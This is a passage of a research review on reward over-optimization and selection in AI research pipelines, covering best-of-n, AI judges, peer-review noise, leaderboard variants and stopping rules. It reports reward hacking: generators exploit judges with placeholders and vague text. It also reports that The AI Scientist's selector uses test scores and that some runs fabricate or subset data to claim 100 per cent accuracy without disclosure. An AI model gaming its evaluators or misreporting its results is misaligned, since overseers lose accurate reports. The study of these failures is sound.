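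In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then changed only what the reward model received when scoring these answers. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the small drop afterwards was within the margin of error. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because the clear decline disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format. With a second reward model, from the Skywork family, accuracy kept improving up to n = 256 with or without the question.

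The same researchers examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Three of the reward models in these combinations lowered accuracy even when choosing between two responses, and lowered it by 8 to 17 percentage points when choosing among 32. Declines therefore seem uncommon with so few responses, but they are concentrated in code, which many research pipelines select. The survey can't rule out declines with more than 32 responses.

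A better scoring method can also flatten the curve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) describe a method called caution, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike its training data, so the size of its error measures unfamiliarity. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's proxy score and picks the response with the highest result.

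On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at n = 512. The decline shrank from 7.8 points to 1.5 with the same candidates and the same range of n, so the peak depends on the score and not on n alone.

Caution worked less well on other problems. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K responses, then tried it on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical tasks. Ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent, and best-of-n with caution still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better than either, with 22.1 per cent at n = 512. Part of caution's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues,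 the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and caution moved it to 996th.

### What carries over to research

The general relationships are the most likely to transfer. A score allows more selection when it is more accurate on the candidates that selection reaches, and the right amount of selection depends on both the score and the type of candidate. The values of n do not transfer, because small changes in a score's errors can move the peak by a factor of ten or more, even for short answers to fixed questions.

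When the gold standard is a model, the curves don't show any errors it shares with the proxy. Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated, and that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. Shared errors will probably make the measured peak come later than the real one.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured over-optimization in creative writing, where there are no correct answers. They trained a gold model on Reddit votes on stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They then trained story generators against smaller AI judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, generators trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak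 gold rating than generators trained with judges that answered immediately. One generator's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training.

The gold ratings are open to doubt. In one of the settings where the immediate judges did better, 94 per cent of the stories from the generator's highest-rated stage had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare the best stories from both types of training, it preferred those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In a research pipeline, an AI reviewer's accuracy on existing papers may not show how well it works as a target for optimization.

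The candidates also differ. Aouad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text at most, so drawing thousands took little compute. A research candidate may need hours of computing, and an agent may run only 100 experiments. Most pipelines also build new candidates from earlier winners instead of drawing them independently. This is closer to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n, and the formula that converts n into KL divergence no longer applies. Caution would have another drawback in research, because a method that penalizes unfamiliar candidates would also penalize original ones.

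The largest obstacle is that nobody has a gold score for research value. A laboratory can still measure part of the curve if it has a resource-intensive check that it trusts more than the proxy, such as accuracy on fresh data or a replication. If it applies that check to 200 independently generated scripts, it can average over all subsets of size n to estimate how well the script with the highest proxy score would do on the check, for any n up to 200. The estimate covers only what the check measures and does not establish what happens above n = 200.

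## How closely scores of research track its value

A pipeline's gain from selection depends on the correlation r between its score and true value, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers have instead compared scores with measures that should be closer to true value, such as a second committee's verdict, later citations, or the results of carrying out an idea.

### Human review of finished papers

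In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014.

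In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If the errors peculiar to one committee are unrelated to true value, the correlation between either committee's scores and true value can be at most √0.59, or 0.77. It will be lower if both committees make the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the experiment, point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees could agree by favouring papers with many references and still choose badly.

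They also estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in a reviewer's score is opinion that other reviewers don't share. Averaging several reviewers' scores should remove much of this variation. If reviewers' errors were independent, the average scores from three reviewers on each committee would have a correlation of 0.75, but the 2014 experiment found only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and influenced each other.

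The committees agreed least about the top papers. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers recommended for talks and "spotlights", the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. But this isn't over-optimization, because papers above a stricter threshold can still be better on average. That would be true of two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.59, even though they would have about half of their top 23 per cent of papers in common and only a quarter of their top 3 per cent.

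Citations provide a check from outside the committees. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of citation counts. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Scores did correlate with citations for the rejected papers that they could trace to later publication. They conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers but not at identifying strong ones.

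Some of this contrast may be a statistical effect, because a correlation shrinks when only the high scorers remain. If scores and citation impact were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation among the top quarter by score would be 0.15, which is about the highest value the data allow. Citations also measure research value imperfectly. Still, the result suggests that such a score is more reliable in a pipeline for discarding weak candidates than for choosing among strong ones.

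### Predicted citations

Seven years is too long for a pipeline to wait for citations, but it may be possible to predict them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge from the titles and abstracts of two papers which had more citations. Their training data contained 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and publication time. The more cited paper in each pair led by at least eight citations and 30 per cent.

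The larger of the two main judges, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 83 per cent of test pairs, including pairs of papers published after its training data ended. An answer counted only if the judge gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. The judge also outperformed its untrained version on pairs of papers by the same academic, so it had learned to do more than recognize famous names.

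However, the test pairs were easier than the choices a pipeline faces. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and a lead of at least 32. If a judge's score had a correlation of 0.5 with impact and both were normally distributed, the judge would order 67 per cent of random pairs correctly, but 79 per cent of pairs that are two standard deviations apart in impact. A judge can therefore be highly accurate on widely separated pairs even if its score correlates only moderately with impact, and a pipeline that has already discarded its weak ideas mostly has to compare close ones.

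Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator. This judge was right on 77 per cent of the main test pairs but only 56 per cent of pairs of biology preprints. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, the generator proposed several follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

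The researchers tested the result by having three other language models vote on whether the trained or the untrained generator had proposed the idea with more potential impact. The larger trained generator won 81.5 per cent of the votes. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned to predict citations, the generator still won 73 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the original margin over 50 per cent therefore required no training on citations, so the generator may largely have learned to produce text that language models prefer.

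Nobody carried out any of the ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The judge was trained on abstracts of completed work, in which a claim of a large improvement is usually based on an experiment. A generator can write the same claim without doing the experiment, which is a case of causal Goodhart. Evaluators that also read only titles and abstracts are unlikely to detect that the experiment is missing.

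### AI judges of ideas

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a more concrete task. It trained a generator to propose answers to research questions taken from accepted conference papers. The judge saw the original paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's core method, and 0 otherwise. A better idea that nobody has published would therefore get 0.

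The researchers tried more than 50 ways of prompting the judge, and the generator exploited many of them. Some ideas became very long, some contained irrelevant detail, and others were vague enough to fit almost anything. In one case the generator left a placeholder instead of an idea. In its reasoning, the judge replaced the placeholder with details from the abstract it had been given, then rewarded the match.

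Salimi and colleagues compared their judges with the majority verdict of seven experts on 177 examples. With a single judge, experts agreed with 85 per cent of the positive rewards. The final design, in which two AI analysts debate and a third model decides, raised this to 100 per cent, but it rewarded only 30 per cent of the ideas that the experts considered matches. That means it rewarded at most 53 examples, so the true error rate among its positive rewards could still be 5 per cent or more. The researchers also used these examples to choose between designs, which may have inflated the chosen design's result. The examples came from earlier training runs, so they may not include exploits that a new generator would find.

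Using several AI judges helps less if they share the same preferences. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three language models and two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings ranked 91 per cent of pairs the same way as Claude Haiku, but only 60 per cent and 53 per cent the same way as the two researchers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings ranked about 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the other researcher.

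Two people are a small sample, and they gave each idea one overall rating, while the language models added up seven scores. Even so, agreement among AI judges seems to be weak evidence that they are right, so the three-model vote on citation-trained ideas is also weaker evidence. AI and human reviewers may look for different things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews.

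### Ideas before and after execution

Experts' opinion of an idea is also a proxy, because they have to guess how the experiments will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested these guesses by having people do the research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

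The same ideas already had grades from an earlier study in which experts had read only the proposals. On a scale from 1 to 10, the averages changed as follows:

| Grade | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

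Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower averages, but those final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

The winner's curse cannot explain this gap, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than picking the top scorers. The experts overrated the AI ideas as a group. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, the weak baselines and the amount of computing required. The people who carried out the projects changed some experimental details but kept the core methods. In six AI projects they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded those projects.

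Overrating all AI ideas equally would not change which ones a pipeline picks. Selecting by grade helps only if ideas with higher grades turn out better, and the evidence for that is discouraging. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between overall grades before and after execution was −0.09. The correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16.

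These figures are very uncertain because they rest on only 24 AI ideas. The 95 per cent interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. If the true correlation were 0.3, near the top of that range, picking the highest-scoring of 100 ideas would gain 0.75 standard deviations of true value, whereas at 0 it would gain nothing. Noise in both sets of grades also pulls the measured correlations towards zero. The study covered a narrow field and an older model, so newer systems may do better, but showing that they do would require carrying out some of their ideas.

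### Signals that software can check

Some designers of AI review tools want to replace opinions with signals that software can detect, such as whether a result replicates, whether it survives changes to the analysis, and whether the researchers registered their plan in advance. Hullman's position paper *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) argues that these signals are poorly justified as general measures of scientific value. She objects to using them to rank or reject research on the basis of value, but accepts automated checks for fake citations, plagiarism or missing code, which test whether a paper is what it claims to be.

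Replication is one of her main examples. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably, while a false one may replicate every time because test data leaked into the training set. Robustness has a similar problem. If a result holds in 80 per cent of alternative analyses, that doesn't make it 80 per cent likely to be true, because the analyst chose the alternatives and they may all share the same flaw.

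Hullman also expects authors to put more effort into whatever the tools reward and less into things that are harder to check, such as better theory. According to her, Baumann and colleagues found that authors could game AI reviewers by having AI rewrite their papers, and called for a moratorium until such reviewers could resist gaming. She doubts that any reviewer based on proxies will ever be able to resist it.

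One reply is that a filter can be useful without being a complete test of quality. In the normal model, a signal with r = 0.2 is a poor guide to any single paper, but the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would still be worth half a standard deviation more than average. Hullman's own calculations partly support this. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, she finds that replication and statistical significance both help identify results with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither helps decide whether a reported effect has the right direction. A designer therefore has to state what a signal is supposed to indicate, which is her main recommendation. The reply also assumes that r stays the same under selection, which is doubtful when a pipeline can rewrite its papers to pass the check.

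### Feedback from outside the laboratory

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre, cut off from the world, would optimize benchmark scores and only appear to approach general superintelligence. He thinks that AI models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks people have left descriptions of the work but no record of doing it. As an example, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

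Reed considers several objections. He argues that more efficient learning would not help if the relevant data do not exist, and that simulation cannot supply data that depend on choices customers or voters have not yet made. An isolated laboratory might instead develop a system that learns quickly after release, but he doubts that the laboratory could identify the best learning method without real problems to test it on.

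One reply to Reed is that much research can get useful feedback inside the data centre. He treats code as an exception because the text is the work, and much machine learning research consists of writing code and running it. The execution study also supports only a narrower version of his argument, because the grades of AI ideas fell after people ran experiments and other experts read the results, before any customer had used the methods. Experiments can show whether a training script works on fresh data, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory needs a better classifier.

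### The scores compared

The table's last column matches each score to one of the three mathematical cases: normal errors, heavy-tailed errors, or a few flawed candidates with very high scores. These matches are inferences from how the scores fail, because no study has measured true value across enough candidates to test them.

| Score | Evidence on its link to value | Known ways it fails | Closest case |
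|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of finished papers | Correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between committees; about 0.05 with citations among accepted papers | Differences of opinion; little information about which good papers will matter | Normal errors, with moderate r at best |
| Predicted citations | 83 per cent accuracy on pairs with large citation gaps; no test on executed ideas | Citations are a proxy; a generator can imitate the abstracts of successful papers | Heavy tails for raw counts; flawed candidates when a generator trains on the judge |
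| AI judges of ideas | Up to 100 per cent precision on a small expert-labelled set; weak agreement with two researchers | Length, vagueness and placeholders; preferences shared between judges | A few flawed candidates |
| Expert grades of ideas before execution | Correlations of −0.32 to 0.21 with grades after execution | Optimism about untested methods, especially in AI ideas | Normal errors, with r possibly near zero |
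| Replication, robustness and preregistration | Useful for some defined targets and not others | Leaked data that replicate perfectly; effort diverted to passing the check | A few flawed candidates |

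## Capping the number of candidates

A cap limits how many candidates a pipeline can choose from. It can apply to ideas, training runs for one idea, random seeds for one script, or papers sent to a venue. For example, again assuming independent errors, a pipeline that submits five papers that deserve rejection has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one past the Automated Reviewer. A cap of two papers lowers this to 77 per cent.

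The formulas for best-of-n assume that the candidates are independent and that n includes all of them. Often neither is true, so the nominal n in a log or paper can be far from the effective n, the number of independent candidates that would produce the same amount of selection.

### Duplicates make the effective number smaller

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers had a language-model agent generate 4,000 short research ideas. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, and only 200 were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. Newer generators may repeat themselves less, but a laboratory can easily run the same count on its own generator.

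If copies of an idea always get the same score, choosing among the 4,000 is no different from choosing among the 200. In the normal model with r = 0.5, the winner is worth 1.37 standard deviations more than average, instead of the 1.81 expected from 4,000 independent ideas. The copies could still be useful if the judge's errors vary independently from copy to copy. With 20 copies of every idea, averaging the scores would then raise r to 0.93 and the winner's value to 2.56. But an AI judge with a fixed preference for some kind of idea will overrate all 20 copies of such an idea equally, and averaging won't correct that.

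Candidates can also be partly alike, such as scripts that all modify one prototype. If every two scores have a correlation of ρ, each score can be written as √ρ·C + √(1 − ρ)·E, where C is common to all the candidates and E is specific to each candidate. C shifts every score equally, so only E affects the choice, and the top score averages √(1 − ρ)·m(n). With ρ = 0.5, 100 candidates create as much selection pressure as about 16 independent ones, and 10,000 create as much as about 190.

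Repeated attempts at the same problem overlap in a similar way. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 27 per cent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The measured rates give 61 per cent, which three attempts would achieve if the problems were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps only partly, because the success rates of Llama and Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80.

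### Unreported attempts make it larger

Suppose that a pipeline tests scripts with a true accuracy of 70 per cent on 1,000 images. Luck gives each measured accuracy a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The best of five equally good scripts will score 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of 100 will score 3.6 points too high. A reader who sees only the winner might take a 3-point improvement seriously, because a single script would have only about a 2 per cent chance of doing so well by luck. A reader who knows that there were 100 scripts would expect at least that much from luck alone. (Scripts that misclassify the same images share some of their luck, which makes the inflation smaller.)

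In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, select in this way. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which a classifier decides whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule.

For each of 20 research projects, the researchers collected a set of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test accuracy. They then made a second version of each set by reversing the test accuracies, so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result. They showed each version ten times to the selector, the part of the system that picks which experiment to develop or report. A selector that ignored test results would choose the same way from both versions.

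Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory chose experiments on validation results alone. With the original test scores, The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the best validation result in 82 per cent of trials and never picked the one with the worst. With the test scores reversed, it picked the best on validation in 31.5 per cent of trials and the worst in 49 per cent. Agent Laboratory shifted less. Its rate of picking the best fell from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent, and its rate of picking the worst rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The selector in both systems can see the test scores, so the test set no longer works as a held-out set.

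The experiment does not show how much this inflates published results, because real experiments rarely have such contradictory scores. The 200 trials in each condition came from only 20 projects, so they provide less evidence than trials from 200 separate projects would. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for a shift as large as The AI Scientist's.

In the example with 1,000 images, capping the candidates at five instead of 100 would halve the inflation, but it would also discard any real improvement the other 95 might have brought. Hiding the test scores from the selector would remove the inflation at any n. Disclosing the number of attempts would not change which candidate is selected, but it would let readers discount the result.

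Disclosure has to cover abandoned runs, which a finished paper seldom mentions. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70 per cent of the time but still missed a third of the affected projects. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated papers.

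Even a strict cap on candidates does not protect against a run that changes the test, because one such run among them is enough to win. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues added wrong labels to the data, which limited genuine test accuracy to about 70 or 80 per cent. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of these runs reported 100 per cent accuracy. The resulting papers sometimes did not mention the change in data.

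### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, plus another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

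The paper's estimate of the advantage is unclear. It puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In the paper's small real experiment, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

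The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputed the estimate. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the top score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in the operator's defence, objects that the simulation mixes luck in the votes with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

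The results for the identical copies support the operator's first point. Their scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 could easily be due to chance. If those are 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points by chance, and less if there were more votes. That is far below 100 points, but it is larger than the gap that separated four models in the experiment.

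The blogger Simon Willison thought the operator's first replies avoided the main issue, which was that a company could test dozens of models, publish the top score and quietly withdraw the rest. He objected that this encourages companies to game the leaderboard. New votes remove luck but do not fully answer this objection, because a variant can be truly better at winning Arena votes without being more useful elsewhere. In one test by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself.

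Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit, for example three variants per company at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Both rules are needed, because a company that tests three variants at a time can still test dozens in a year. LMArena instead promised to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the model received 2,000 new votes. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed several private variants without a fixed limit, and marked their scores as preliminary until they had enough new votes. If 2,000 new votes are added to 3,000 old ones, an 11-point advantage from luck shrinks to 6.6 points, while scoring the model on the new votes alone would remove the advantage.

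### When a false result has a cost

Many pipelines generate candidates until one passes a check, such as a set of software tests, rather than ranking them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this rule on short programming problems. They let language models retry until a program passed the standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

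For a single task, let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and s the chance that it passes at all. Iyengar shows that n attempts produce a correct result with probability

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

This rises towards a/s, the share of passing attempts that are correct. More attempts therefore never do harm if a false result is no worse than no result, but a laboratory that builds on a false result usually loses time and money.

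Suppose that a correct result is worth 1, a false one is worth −c, and giving up is worth 0. Stroebl and colleagues give values based on the model Llama 3.1 8B in an appendix. Easy tasks make up 58 per cent of the total, and each attempt at one has an 87 per cent chance of being correct. The other 42 per cent are hard, and each attempt has a 13 per cent chance. The check passes every correct attempt and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows how likely the process is to end at each attempt.

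| Attempt | Ends with a correct result | Ends with a false result | Ratio of correct to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.62 |

Another attempt is worthwhile as long as the ratio exceeds c. If a false result does as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), the pipeline should stop after two attempts. Its average net value is then 0.47, compared with 0.45 for one attempt and 0.43 for unlimited attempts. If a false result does twice as much harm (c = 2), one attempt is best, with a net value of 0.34, compared with 0.15 for unlimited attempts. If c is above 5.1, the pipeline should not try at all. The ratio levels off near 0.60, so if c is below that, there is no reason to stop.

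The ratio falls because the easy tasks finish early. After two failures, 97 per cent of the remaining tasks are hard. If every task were equally difficult, the ratio would be the same at each attempt, and the best number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited. The falling ratio is a reason to cap the retries per idea, which need not reduce the number of ideas. It also means a result that passes on the tenth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

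Stroebl and colleagues found similar results in real data. They collected 200 attempts per problem, and with a penalty of 4 for a false result, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. With low penalties, some models did best with many more attempts, and the researchers could not identify why. The cap depends largely on how much harm a false result does in practice, and they offer no evidence on this.

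### Choosing a cap

To choose a cap for best-of-n, a laboratory can use the method described earlier, which checks a random sample of N candidates and averages over all subsets of size n. If vᵢ is the check's result for the candidate with the i-th lowest score, the winner's estimated value is

Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The designer finds the n at which this estimate peaks and sets the cap somewhat lower. In the earlier example with one flawed script in 1,000, the peak is near n = 80. Using an eighth of that number loses 0.29 standard deviations of true value, while using eight times that number loses 0.69.

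The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches N, because it increasingly depends on the few top scorers. With N = 200 and r = 0.5, its standard error grows from about 0.2 at n = 20 to 0.5 at n = 100, while the winner's value should rise by only 0.32. Rare flaws are even harder to find. If one script in 1,000 is flawed, a sample of 200 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no flawed scripts.

When scoring a script takes much less work than checking it, checking only the winners makes more sense. The laboratory could score 2,000 scripts in 20 groups of 100 and check the top scorer in each group. This would estimate the value of best-of-100 with a standard error of about 0.2, using a tenth of the checks. It would also have an 86 per cent chance of exposing a flaw that occurs in one script in 1,000, because a script with the flaw wins its group and is therefore checked.

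Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, is evidence that a small sample can be enough to plan a budget when answers are easy to check. It fits a model of task difficulty and checking errors to a sample with known answers, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task, and predicts how best to spend a fixed budget. In tests on mathematics, science and programming, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects all its predictions equally does no harm. But when the system picks the top scorer, SPLIT is no better than simple curve fitting at predicting results far beyond its sample, so a laboratory has reason not to set a cap far above the n it has tested.

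Research pipelines usually lack the known answers. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, each idea took an average of 103 hours. At that rate, checking 200 ideas would take about ten years of full-time work, and checking 20 group winners would take about one. Using AI judges would take less work, but Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. The rule that ties the limit on selection to the amount of comparison data doesn't give a starting point either.

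A checked sample also applies only to the generator and score it was drawn from, so a laboratory that changes either has to check new candidates. Even within a single run, building on earlier winners changes the mix of candidates, so a cap based on independent first drafts may be too high by the third or fourth round.

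## Stopping the search early

Early stopping limits how many rounds a pipeline builds on its earlier winners. A designer has to choose what the pipeline monitors, what triggers the stop, and which candidate the pipeline returns.

The simplest rule is to stop when the proxy score stops improving, for example after ten rounds without a new best. This saves computing, but it cannot detect over-optimization, because the proxy score keeps rising while that happens. To stop over-optimization, the pipeline has to monitor something the search does not optimize, such as accuracy on a second set of images, or rely on an assumption about how far the proxy can be trusted.

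By the time the trigger stops the search, the latest winner may already be worse than one from several rounds earlier. A pipeline that has kept its earlier winners can go back to one of them, but it can also do this after using its whole budget. With a good enough check, stopping early therefore saves computing but doesn't improve the result.

### How noise can send a long search downhill

Under best-of-n, normal errors of equal size never lower the winner's expected true value. A search that builds on its winners can lack this protection. Suppose a pipeline tries one change at a time to a training script, scores the old and new versions on separate random splits of the data, and keeps the change if the new version looks better. Let the real effects of the proposed changes be normal with mean −μ and standard deviation τ, and let measurement add a normal error with standard deviation σ. With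 s = √(τ² + σ²), the changes that the pipeline keeps have an average real effect of

−μ + (τ²/s) · h(μ/s),

where h(x) is the standard normal density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x.

Suppose τ = 1 and σ = 2. Early in the search, when half of all changes help (μ = 0), each change the pipeline keeps adds 0.36 to true value on average. Later, when the easy improvements are gone and a typical change does harm (μ = 1), the pipeline still keeps about a third of the changes, and each of these lowers true value by 0.51 on average. This happens because there are fewer real improvements to find, while the measurement noise stays the same.

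A well-timed stop would prevent this decline, but so would a more precise comparison. With μ = 1, the changes the pipeline keeps are harmless on average once σ falls to about 0.9. Scoring both versions on the same images reduces σ, because any luck they share cancels out. A pipeline that stores the old version's score instead of measuring it again is also partly protected, because a version that won by luck keeps its high score and is harder to beat.

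### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires a bound on how far the proxy differs from true value, but doesn't require measuring true value during the search.

They study small simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they describe it by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The possible combinations of frequencies form a region with flat sides, and every reward function has a direction in this region along which it rises fastest. They measure the disagreement between the proxy reward and the true reward by the angle θ between their directions.

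Following a proxy can raise true reward at first and then lower it. Suppose someone is walking in a walled field where true reward rises towards the north and proxy reward rises fastest on a bearing of 60°, so θ is 60°. If they follow the proxy from the middle of the field, they gain half a metre north for every metre walked. Once they reach the wall, they can only raise the proxy further by walking along the wall. If the wall runs on a bearing of 100°, each metre raises the proxy by 0.77 but takes them 0.17 metres south. With a wall on a bearing of 20°, the proxy rises by the same amount and they gain 0.94 metres north.

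A long search hits many such walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the search always takes the steepest available route, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the way. Their rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy gain per unit of distance < G · sin θ,

where G is the steepest rate at which the proxy can rise. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.) A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction gains G cos φ. The true reward's direction can be up to φ + θ away from the step, and the step lowers true reward if that angle is more than 90°. This becomes possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

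In a search that starts inside the region, the proxy initially rises at the rate G, so the rule is to stop when its rate of gain falls below a set fraction of G. That fraction is 17 per cent for θ = 10°, 50 per cent for θ = 30° and 87 per cent for θ = 60°. In the field, the search would stop at either wall, because the rate there is 77 per cent of G, below the 87 per cent threshold, even though one of the walls leads north. The true reward could lie on either side of the proxy, so the rule is based on the worse case.

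Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in 30,400 cases, using grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated worlds. With full optimization, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. With the rule, true reward never fell, but stopping early often lost a lot of it. The average loss ranged from 10 per cent in the random worlds to 44 per cent in the worlds with a cliff. In the four-fifths of cases where full optimization caused no decline, stopping early could only reduce true reward. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

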